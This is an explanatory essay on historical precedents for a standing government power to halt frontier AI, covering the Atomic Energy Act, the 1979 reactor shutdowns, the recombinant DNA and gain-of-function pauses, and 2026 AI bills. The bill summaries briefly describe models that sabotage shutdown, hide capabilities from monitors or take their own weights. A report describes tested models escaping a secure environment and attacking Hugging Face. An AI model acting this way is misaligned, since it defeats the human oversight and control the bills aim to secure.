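# Historical precedents cited for and against a standing government power to halt AI

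## What a standing power to halt means, and how to test a precedent for it

A standing halt authority is a power, set in law before any crisis, that lets a government body order private parties to stop an activity. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether governments should hold such a power over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the argument is about history, and four cases come up repeatedly: the US Atomic Energy Act; the pause on some genetic engineering that biologists called in 1974, and the conference that followed in 1975 at Asilomar, California; the US government's refusal from 2014 to 2017 to fund certain experiments on dangerous viruses; and the laws against cloning human beings.

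These cases differ in what would have happened to someone who carried on regardless. That difference matters a great deal when deciding what power a government should have over an AI company, but people who cite the cases tend to treat them all as times when society stopped a technology.

- Under a standing halt authority, an official orders the stop and the law punishes refusal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a company to shut down a reactor.
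- A voluntary moratorium is an agreement among researchers or firms to stop, with no legal penalty for carrying on. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms) was one of these.
- A funding pause is a government's refusal to pay for certain work. The 2014 pause covered gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties and in this debate means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. A privately funded laboratory could lawfully go on.
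- A statutory prohibition forbids a defined act outright, so nobody has to order a stop. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo in a woman.

Licensing belongs near the top of that list. When an activity legally requires a permit, the body that issues the permit can usually suspend or revoke it, so a licensing law contains a power to halt even if the law doesn't use that term.

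In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes voluntary pledges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models outran their safeguards, and says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Whether or not that criticism is fair, no law obliges the companies to keep such pledges.

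### What the AI proposals would do

Three proposals appeared in Washington between July and October 2026. The earliest, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is also the clearest example of a standing power to halt AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The power would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices for cloud services. It would apply only to companies that offer outsiders access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company could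 ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington for review within 60 days.

Before any of this, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would qualify if they resulted from behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend. So would a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, even if nobody was hurt.

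Incidents during structured testing do not count under the bill, which could be a problem. Shortly before Lieu introduced the bill, AI models being tested in a supposedly secure environment broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. A lawyer could argue that the attack happened during a test or outside one, yet it is the kind of event the bill is meant to address. The bill also deals with models already in service, so on the most natural reading, the Secretary could order little if a company were training a more dangerous successor that it had not yet offered to anyone.

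By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, is mainly a statutory prohibition, with a pause and a licensing system attached. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the prohibited systems as those that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems that take 10^25 or more computing operations to train. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans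 before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill's main difference from the Kill Switch Act is that it would not require an official to find that anything had gone wrong. The ban would instead depend on how the bill defines the systems it covers. People could argue for years over whether a system can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and some would say that current models already do. When the bill appeared, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

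The third proposal came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would itself be regulated under the proposal. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for government authority "beyond what exists in current law" to block dangerous deployments. The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers.

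Under that draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that the department would then have to satisfy a judge in Washington before issuing an order.

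The Kill Switch Act puts the order before the court's involvement, whereas Anthropic's draft puts the court first. But the draft would allow a halt before anyone was harmed, while the Kill Switch Act requires an incident. Safety advocates mostly focused on the draft's court requirement and high threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

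### The halt that needed no halt law

Hashim's complaint makes sense only if the government can already stop a model, as it did in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order with a clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both.

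An export control restricts what may go abroad or to foreigners, but it does not forbid selling to Americans. The block presumably reached Americans because a company that serves a model over the internet cannot easily tell which users are foreign, so the safe way to comply is to cut everybody off. The block was temporary, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted, but its effect spread beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and the broad launch waited until the administration approved it in July.

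By the end of June, David Krueger, an AI researcher who favours stopping development, had responded to the controls with a column titled *Trump’s Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (Krueger, 2026). The episode is good evidence that a government can take a frontier model away from a leading company, but much weaker evidence that an international moratorium is possible. One government acted against one company, which ran its models on servers it controlled and which complied. Nobody had to stop a training run, find a hidden data centre or persuade China to agree.

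Adam Conner argues that the government exceeded its powers in the same events. His article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes what is in effect a licensing regime, run in near-total secrecy "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". He worries about favouritism. An administration already fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's without outsiders knowing why. Conner still thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

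Both readings can be right. The June controls are evidence that a halt is feasible and that a government can improvise one from a law written for something else. They weaken the claim that a government can't act without a new statute, but they also add to the case for one that says who may act and who may check them.

### Who cites what

The best-known list of precedents is in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published in March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before and gave four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children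 inherit), gain-of-function research and eugenics.

None of the four precedents is a standing halt authority. Legislatures in many countries passed laws banning cloning and germline modification, and the American pause on gain-of-function research was a funding decision. Eugenics differs because governments carried out much of it themselves, through sterilisation laws, so ending it meant states giving up a power over people. The four cases show that societies sometimes decline to do things that science has made possible, which may be enough to support the signatories' first request, a voluntary pause. They provide very little evidence about whether an official with the power to stop a private company would use it well.

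Sanders and Casar prefer nuclear comparisons. They liken their maximum sentence of 20 years to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and Sanders has invoked Ronald Reagan's treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. These are separate precedents, because the penalties come from a domestic law that binds private people, while the treaty bound two governments over weapons they owned.

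Others cite ordinary industrial regulation, which gets less attention than it deserves. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect hazardous conditions. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, compared the Kill Switch Act to Australian and German laws on critical infrastructure. Either is arguably a closer match than a ban on cloning for a bill about shutting off a running system after an incident.

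Sceptics generally argue that "halt AI" is not yet definite enough for any precedent to support. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. This objection is only partly fair to the Kill Switch Act, which names the official, lists the actions and defines the incidents that would justify them. Still, one of those incidents is a model pursuing an unintended goal in a "high-stakes context", which leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion.

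Marlin, who supports such a law in principle, told Computer Weekly that criminals can run open or foreign copies that an American order can't reach, that a false alarm could shut down something critical, and that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for attackers. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen dismissed the bill as policy based on science fiction.

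Officials may also be unable to carry out a halt order. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined the crudest option, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

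### Five questions for a precedent

Both sides of this argument can easily pick only the precedents that support them. Michael Vermeer's 2024 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, helps correct for this by comparing AI with four earlier technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Advocates of a halt power often cite nuclear technology and genetic engineering but seldom mention encryption. The US government had legal authority to control exports of strong encryption products and used it through the 1990s, then largely gave it up in 2000 after the software had spread abroad anyway. Sceptics can be just as selective by citing encryption and leaving out enriched uranium. Which of these technologies AI resembles depends on facts about AI that history cannot settle, such as whether building a dangerous model takes scarce physical equipment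 or only a copied file.

Some advocates admit the difficulty. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to build the capacity to switch off dangerous AI development, concede that no analogy for such an off switch is perfect. An imperfect analogy can still be informative, provided that one knows where it breaks. Five questions help to find the place:

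1. Who could order the stop, and under what law? The answer may be "nobody", as with a voluntary moratorium.
2. Whom did it reach? A rule that binds only the recipients of government grants would leave a privately funded AI company alone.
3. What started it, and what ended it? The Kill Switch Act waits for an incident, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would begin at once and end when a new department was ready.
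4. Did it hold, and at what cost? The cost includes useful work that nobody did, and any abuse of the power.
5. Does the reason it held apply to AI?

People most often skip the last question, about why a stop held. A stop may hold because the activity has a choke point, a scarce input such as enriched uranium or advanced chips that a government can restrict to control the activity. It may also hold because few people wanted to do the activity, or because everyone who could do it depended on the same funder. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, but the companies building it badly want to continue and do not depend on government grants.

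## The Atomic Energy Act: a halt power written into law in advance

The Atomic Energy Act is the American law on nuclear weapons, nuclear materials and reactors. Congress passed it in 1946, a year after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and rewrote it in 1954. Of the four cases, it is the only one that is clearly a standing power to halt. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

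### From monopoly to licence

The original law, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), left private companies so little nuclear work that the government hardly needed a power to halt them. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, whoever had produced it. Nobody else could own a plant able to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission could supply small amounts to researchers and hospitals, and it had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Even uranium ore generally could not change hands without a licence after it was mined.

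Congress treated nuclear information in much the same way. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but data about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment they exist. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this "born secret" doctrine applies even to a student who works out a bomb design without seeing any classified document. The definition in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* also covers data on producing fissile material and using it to generate energy, but excludes any data the government has declassified.

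The 1954 law let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel, and Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964. The regulator controlled the companies through their licences. Under the U.S. Code, it can revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for failing to run the plant as the licence requires, or for breaking the Act or its regulations. It can also revoke a licence if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing it, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

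After revoking a licence, the regulator can take the nuclear material back immediately. In cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, it can seize the material or run the plant itself before going through the usual procedures. It must pay for using the plant. Anyone whose interests are affected by a suspension or revocation can ask for a hearing.

The Act's emergency power applies only after Congress has declared a war or national emergency. The U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* then lets the regulator suspend any licence when the common defence requires it. The reactor shutdowns described below relied on the ordinary licensing power.

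The penalty for illegal nuclear weapons work is much harsher than the 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, though the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders likens the two. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon without authority, and the Code's *Violation of specific sections* sets the punishment at 25 years to life. Congress added the 25-year minimum in 2004. Before then, the maximum was ten years unless the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

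Someone who wilfully runs an unlicensed reactor without such a motive still faces at most ten years in prison. This offence is arguably the closer comparison for a company that trains a forbidden model to sell it, and the AI bill would double the sentence.

### Five reactors in March 1979

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian reactors. Four years later it ordered five of them shut because of a mistake in a computer program.

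Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, had used the program to calculate whether pipes in the plants' safety systems would survive an earthquake. An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down, and the program added the two loads with their plus and minus signs, so they could cancel. If the sideways motion put a load of +10 on a pipe and the vertical motion put −8, the program would record a load of 2. The accepted method takes the square root of the sum of the squares, √(10² + 8²), which is about 12.8. A pipe that passed the program's calculation might therefore break in an earthquake and disable the systems meant to cool the reactor afterwards.

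The problem took months to surface. In October 1978 Stone & Webster told the operator of Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, about an error it had found while checking the effect of some unexpectedly heavy valves. In December the operator reported it had resolved the matter. NRC inspectors kept asking questions, and at a meeting on 8 March 1979 the operator explained how the program combined the loads. The operator stopped the reactor the next day. From 10 to 12 March NRC staff reviewed the Beaver Valley calculations at Stone & Webster's offices, and the firm told them it had used the same program for the Surry plant in Virginia.

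On 13 March Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation at the NRC, issued the orders. In the orders for the two Surry reactors, Denton (1979) cited the 1954 Act and the Commission's rules, and found that public health and safety required immediate action. Surry 1 had 48 hours to reach cold shutdown. The company had 20 days to answer and could request a hearing, but it had to shut the reactor down first. Surry 2 was already down for repairs and Beaver Valley was already down because of the pipe problem, so the orders shut down at most three running reactors.

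The orders' end dates come from the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*. Kenneke (1979) estimated the costs in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, an internal memo from April. They are what the owners were paying each day for replacement power, minus what they saved on nuclear fuel.

| Reactor | NRC allowed operation | Time under the order | Extra cost per day |
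|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 24 May 1979 | 72 days | $450,000 |
| FitzPatrick, New York | 14 August 1979 | 154 days | $435,000 at full output |
| Beaver Valley 1 | August 1979 | about 5 months | $160,000 |
| Surry 1 | 22 August 1979 | 162 days | $340,000 |
| Surry 2 | still down for other repairs | not applicable | not applicable |

Multiplying the days by the daily costs gives very roughly $160 million to $180 million in 1979 dollars, depending on how much power FitzPatrick would have generated. That leaves out the engineering work and the rise in oil prices during the year. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, points out in *without regard to economic and social* that the shutdown came during the Iranian oil crisis, and says it raised American oil demand by 180,000 barrels a day. The Energy Department estimates in Kenneke's memo total only about 114,000 barrels a day, even counting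 Surry 2, though that was still a lot of oil to need during a shortage.

The NRC's lawyers advised that it had "no authority or competence to consider broad economic factors" such as oil imports, and Kenneke noted that neither the staff nor the companies were comparing the risk of running the plants with the cost of keeping them shut. Denton had told Congress that each site had between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an earthquake stronger than the plant's design allowed for. Over Surry 1's 162 days, that is a chance of between about 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 22,500. The error meant that a weaker, more likely earthquake might also have been dangerous, so although the danger in any given month was small, nobody could say how small.

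Milder measures would not have helped much. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, told Congress in June 1979 that running the reactors at lower power would leave the stresses in the pipes unchanged, that nobody could predict earthquakes well enough to keep watch for one, and that adding staff would not strengthen the pipes.

The procedure itself may have prolonged the shutdown. Kenneke reported that the companies preferred doing more calculations to installing new hardware, apparently because they feared that a design change would require a hearing before restart. But the NRC eventually let Surry 1 restart before its owner had finished analysing the pipe supports outside the containment building. The conditions included a 60-day deadline for that work and a promise to shut down if an earthquake struck.

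This is close to an ideal precedent for advocates of a halt power over AI. An official stopped named plants on evidence of a flaw, before anyone was hurt, and the companies obeyed. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would make the Secretary of Homeland Security wait for an incident. The NRC has also shut a plant because of its staff's conduct rather than its equipment. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shut after finding operators asleep on duty, and it kept both reactors down for about two years.

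But a regulator with the power to halt may still use it badly. Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979, fifteen days after Denton's orders. A relief valve had stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, without serious damage, and the NRC had not acted on the warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) also criticizes the NRC as inconsistent for letting California's Diablo Canyon plant keep running with unresolved earthquake problems after shutting other plants for similar ones.

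### Why the power held

Sceptics object that the nuclear law came after the bomb. This objection is right about weapons but weaker for reactors. By 1946 the government had built the weapons, used two of them and run the whole industry in secret, so Congress was keeping control of something the state already had. Frontier AI, by contrast, grew up in private companies, which have customers, investors and lobbyists. For reactors, however, Congress wrote the licensing law in 1954, three years before America's first full-scale nuclear power station started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, so reactor companies never had a period of unlicensed operation to defend.

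The more serious objection is that nuclear technology has a choke point. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, specialised plants. A reactor is also enormous, expensive and fixed in place, so an order to stop Surry 1 was effective.

The same Act was much less effective at controlling information. Also in March 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had put together from public sources and interviews. As Zhang and Henderson recount, the government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a judge reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction. The order became pointless about six months later, in September, when a newspaper published similar information.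 The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. The order against the reactors, by contrast, stayed in force until the NRC lifted it.

Secrecy also hindered research. Because the definition of restricted data covered energy production, engineers outside the government could not freely study reactors until officials declassified the information. Secrecy did not stop the bomb from spreading to other countries, although no terrorist group is known to have built one. It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to that, but I lean towards the difficulty of getting fissile material as the main reason, given how much a magazine writer could work out from public sources.

 

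### Whether regulation stalled nuclear power

Critics also blame the regulator for the long stagnation of American nuclear power. OODA Loop, a technology analysis site, calls the old Atomic Energy Commission a cautionary tale for anyone who wants the government to own AI infrastructure. Utilities have cancelled more than 100 reactor orders since the 1970s, and the country built very few new plants after the 1980s.

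Regulation was part of the reason reactor construction declined. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added requirements while dozens of plants were under construction, and builders had to redo finished work. But orders had already fallen from about 40 reactors in 1973 to four in 1975. Electricity demand had been growing by around 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed by more than half after the 1973 oil shock. Utilities no longer needed so many power stations, and high interest rates made those that were slow and expensive to build especially unattractive.

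The evidence on construction costs is also mixed. In a 2020 paper in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as labour supervision. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Some of the soft costs may themselves be a response to regulation, so the two can't be fully separated. Still, the evidence doesn't support blaming the NRC for most of the decline.

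President Trump sided with the critics. On 23 May 2025 he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its cautious assumptions about low doses of radiation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the administration was weakening independent oversight to speed up construction. The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the president had fired him without cause, contrary to the law protecting members of independent agencies.

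The stagnation argument is mainly about needing permission to build, not about the power to stop a running reactor. The 1979 orders cost far less than a single new plant. The argument is therefore stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would require companies to get approval before developing advanced AI, than against a law that only lets an official stop a model already in service.

### Carrying the Act over to AI

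Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and few companies can make them. But chips have many ordinary uses, private companies already own millions, and a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A government could plausibly stop a large training run by restricting access to chips, but it would have much more trouble recalling a model whose weights were already public. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that the difficulty of verifying compliance makes AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

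An AI company would also have more reason than a utility to fight a halt order. Utilities had captive customers and could ask state regulators to let them pass on their costs. When the five reactors closed, the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979) warned that customers would probably pay more for electricity. An AI company under a halt order could lose its customers to a rival within weeks.

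In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She compares an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Unlike a missile, a released model does its damage indirectly and later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving such decisions to one person. She does not oppose restraint, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

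The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, cites the Act's 1954 revision as proof that clear, centralised federal rules can help private industry grow while the country competes with a great power. That is a fair reading of what Congress wanted, but the companies entered a market in which the government owned their fuel and could revoke their licences. The 1954 Act is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that commercial growth and a halt power are incompatible.

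The government could use the existing Act on AI only in narrow cases. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating restricted data, and that if this information can be retrieved from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be "born secret". The Act's rules on restricted data would not cover a model that helps with biological weapons or escapes its developer's control. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* places the Act among the less promising existing powers and concludes that a full system of oversight would need new legislation.

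New legislation modelled on the Act would raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Act a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they warn that courts would treat classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The *Progressive* case is little help as a precedent because it ended before any higher court ruled on it.

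Mark and Scher expect licensing of model releases to fare better. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing system with proper procedures would probably survive even if courts disagreed. They worry more that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. The 1979 case suggests that setting standards is the slow part. Denton issued his orders only five days after the March meeting, but he was enforcing earthquake standards that the NRC already had. No such standard yet exists for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to run.

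## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research: pauses by consent and by funding

Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 because eleven colleagues asked them to. Nobody in the federal government then had power over genetic engineers comparable to the power Harold Denton used to shut down the Surry 1 reactor. In 2014, the government stopped paying for some experiments on viruses.

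### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to put recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The biologists mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists began to worry about what would happen if bacteria carrying dangerous genes, such as those from a tumour virus, got out of a laboratory and into people.

Paul Berg of Stanford met several colleagues in 1974 to talk it over. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the historian David Kaiser and co-authors quote one of them, David Baltimore of MIT, recalling of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". In July the group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment:

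- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that those bacteria did not already carry, or combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell, such as the small rings of bacterial DNA called plasmids.

The letter asked only for careful thought before anyone joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It did not restrict other recombinant work, so the pause was much narrower than a moratorium on genetic engineering. Scientists largely complied, even though, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out, the technique had not harmed anyone.

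### From Asilomar to Cambridge city hall

In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They also agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

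The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, but a company spending its own money could lawfully ignore them. Compliance is still a "term and condition of award," according to an NIH summary (2026), although the guidelines now cover all recombinant work at an institution that NIH supports.

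Some local governments wanted tighter restrictions than the NIH guidelines imposed. On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the experiments at Harvard and MIT. In July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on work that needed the two highest levels of containment, and it later extended the moratorium by three months. The moratorium was formally a "good faith" one, but the universities honoured it under threat of a complete ban.

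A review board of local residents met twice a week through the autumn to question the scientists and hear them debate each other. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance based on the board's work. The ordinance set up a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which the federal guidelines did not require, and it applied to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it. It is a more useful precedent for a halt power than Asilomar because its rules were legally binding and covered private companies.

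Congress considered similar measures for the whole country. Senator Edward Kennedy's 1977 bill would have created a commission to license and inspect recombinant DNA laboratories, including private ones. A House bill from Representative Paul Rogers would have put the health department in charge of regulation. Many biologists lobbied against such laws, and the evidence increasingly supported their case. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and by the end of 1978 all the bills had died.

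NIH then began to relax its guidelines. A revision that took effect in January 1979 reduced the precautions required for many experiments, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good laboratory practice. The guidelines have lasted, but in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Like the guidelines, the new policy would bind institutions through their grants.

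### What the recombinant DNA pause can support

Advocates of pausing AI cite the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research because scientists stopped before anyone got hurt. Sceptics reply that the research posed little danger. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, soon campaigned against the controls that followed. But most of the affected experiments waited only about seven months, until the Asilomar conference, which was a short delay given that nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was small. The case also poses a problem for advocates, because much of the reassurance came from research done under containment after the pause. A pause on AI would need some way of learning whether the models were dangerous while nobody was building them.

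Conditions also favoured the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of them depended on the same funder. The technique had no products yet, so scientists who waited lost some months and perhaps a discovery, but no company lost customers. Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they are already selling the technology and competing for the same customers.

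Kaiser and co-authors instead conclude from this history that expert self-policing has rarely been enough. They emphasise the months of negotiation in Cambridge and other towns, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley, none of which simply adopted the federal rules. They also describe an earlier attempt at self-policing that went worse. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and they refused. When some journals later held papers back, Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the American literature and took it as confirmation that a nuclear weapon was possible.

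The Cambridge case is good evidence that the public can regulate a technical field without wrecking it. The city became a biotechnology centre nicknamed Genetown, although Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway. The case is weaker evidence that self-policing would have failed, because laboratories in towns without an ordinance worked under the NIH guidelines alone and had no recombinant DNA disaster either. If the danger was as small as most biologists came to believe, neither system faced a hard test in the 1970s.

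Stanford law professor Hank Greely wrote in *On Asilomars* (Stanford Law School, 2015) that a couple of examples are too few to show whether the Asilomar process works. He counted the government's gain-of-function pause as only a "kind of" Asilomar because officials had imposed it from above.

### What the government stopped paying for in 2014

In 2012 two research teams with NIH funding reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Supporters said the experiments would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought an accident with such a virus could start one.

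In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta may have been exposed to anthrax. In July, the public learned that forgotten smallpox vials had been found on the NIH campus and that a CDC shipment had been contaminated with H5N1. None of these incidents at government laboratories involved an engineered virus, but they made it harder to argue that accidents happened only in badly run laboratories.

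The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October. It covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. SARS and MERS are both severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. A list of questions and answers that the U.S. Government (2014) published in November explained what would happen to work already under way:

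| Work covered by the pause | What the government did |
|---|---|
| New projects seeking federal money | Refused to fund them |
| Existing projects under federal contracts | Stopped them |
| Existing projects under federal grants | Asked scientists to pause voluntarily |
| Projects without federal money | Asked scientists to pause voluntarily |

The request to grant holders had some force because NIH also withheld continuation funding, so a scientist who carried on would eventually need another source of money. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

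NIH first sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The pause eventually covered 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Ten of these then received exemptions, leaving 11 paused. Five of the exemptions were for work on influenza and five for work on MERS, according to The Blaze (2017), citing the *New York Times*.

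### Why one year became three

The government allowed six months for an advisory board to make recommendations and three more for officials to write a policy. The board took about 19 months, until May 2016, and officials took about 19 more to write the policy.

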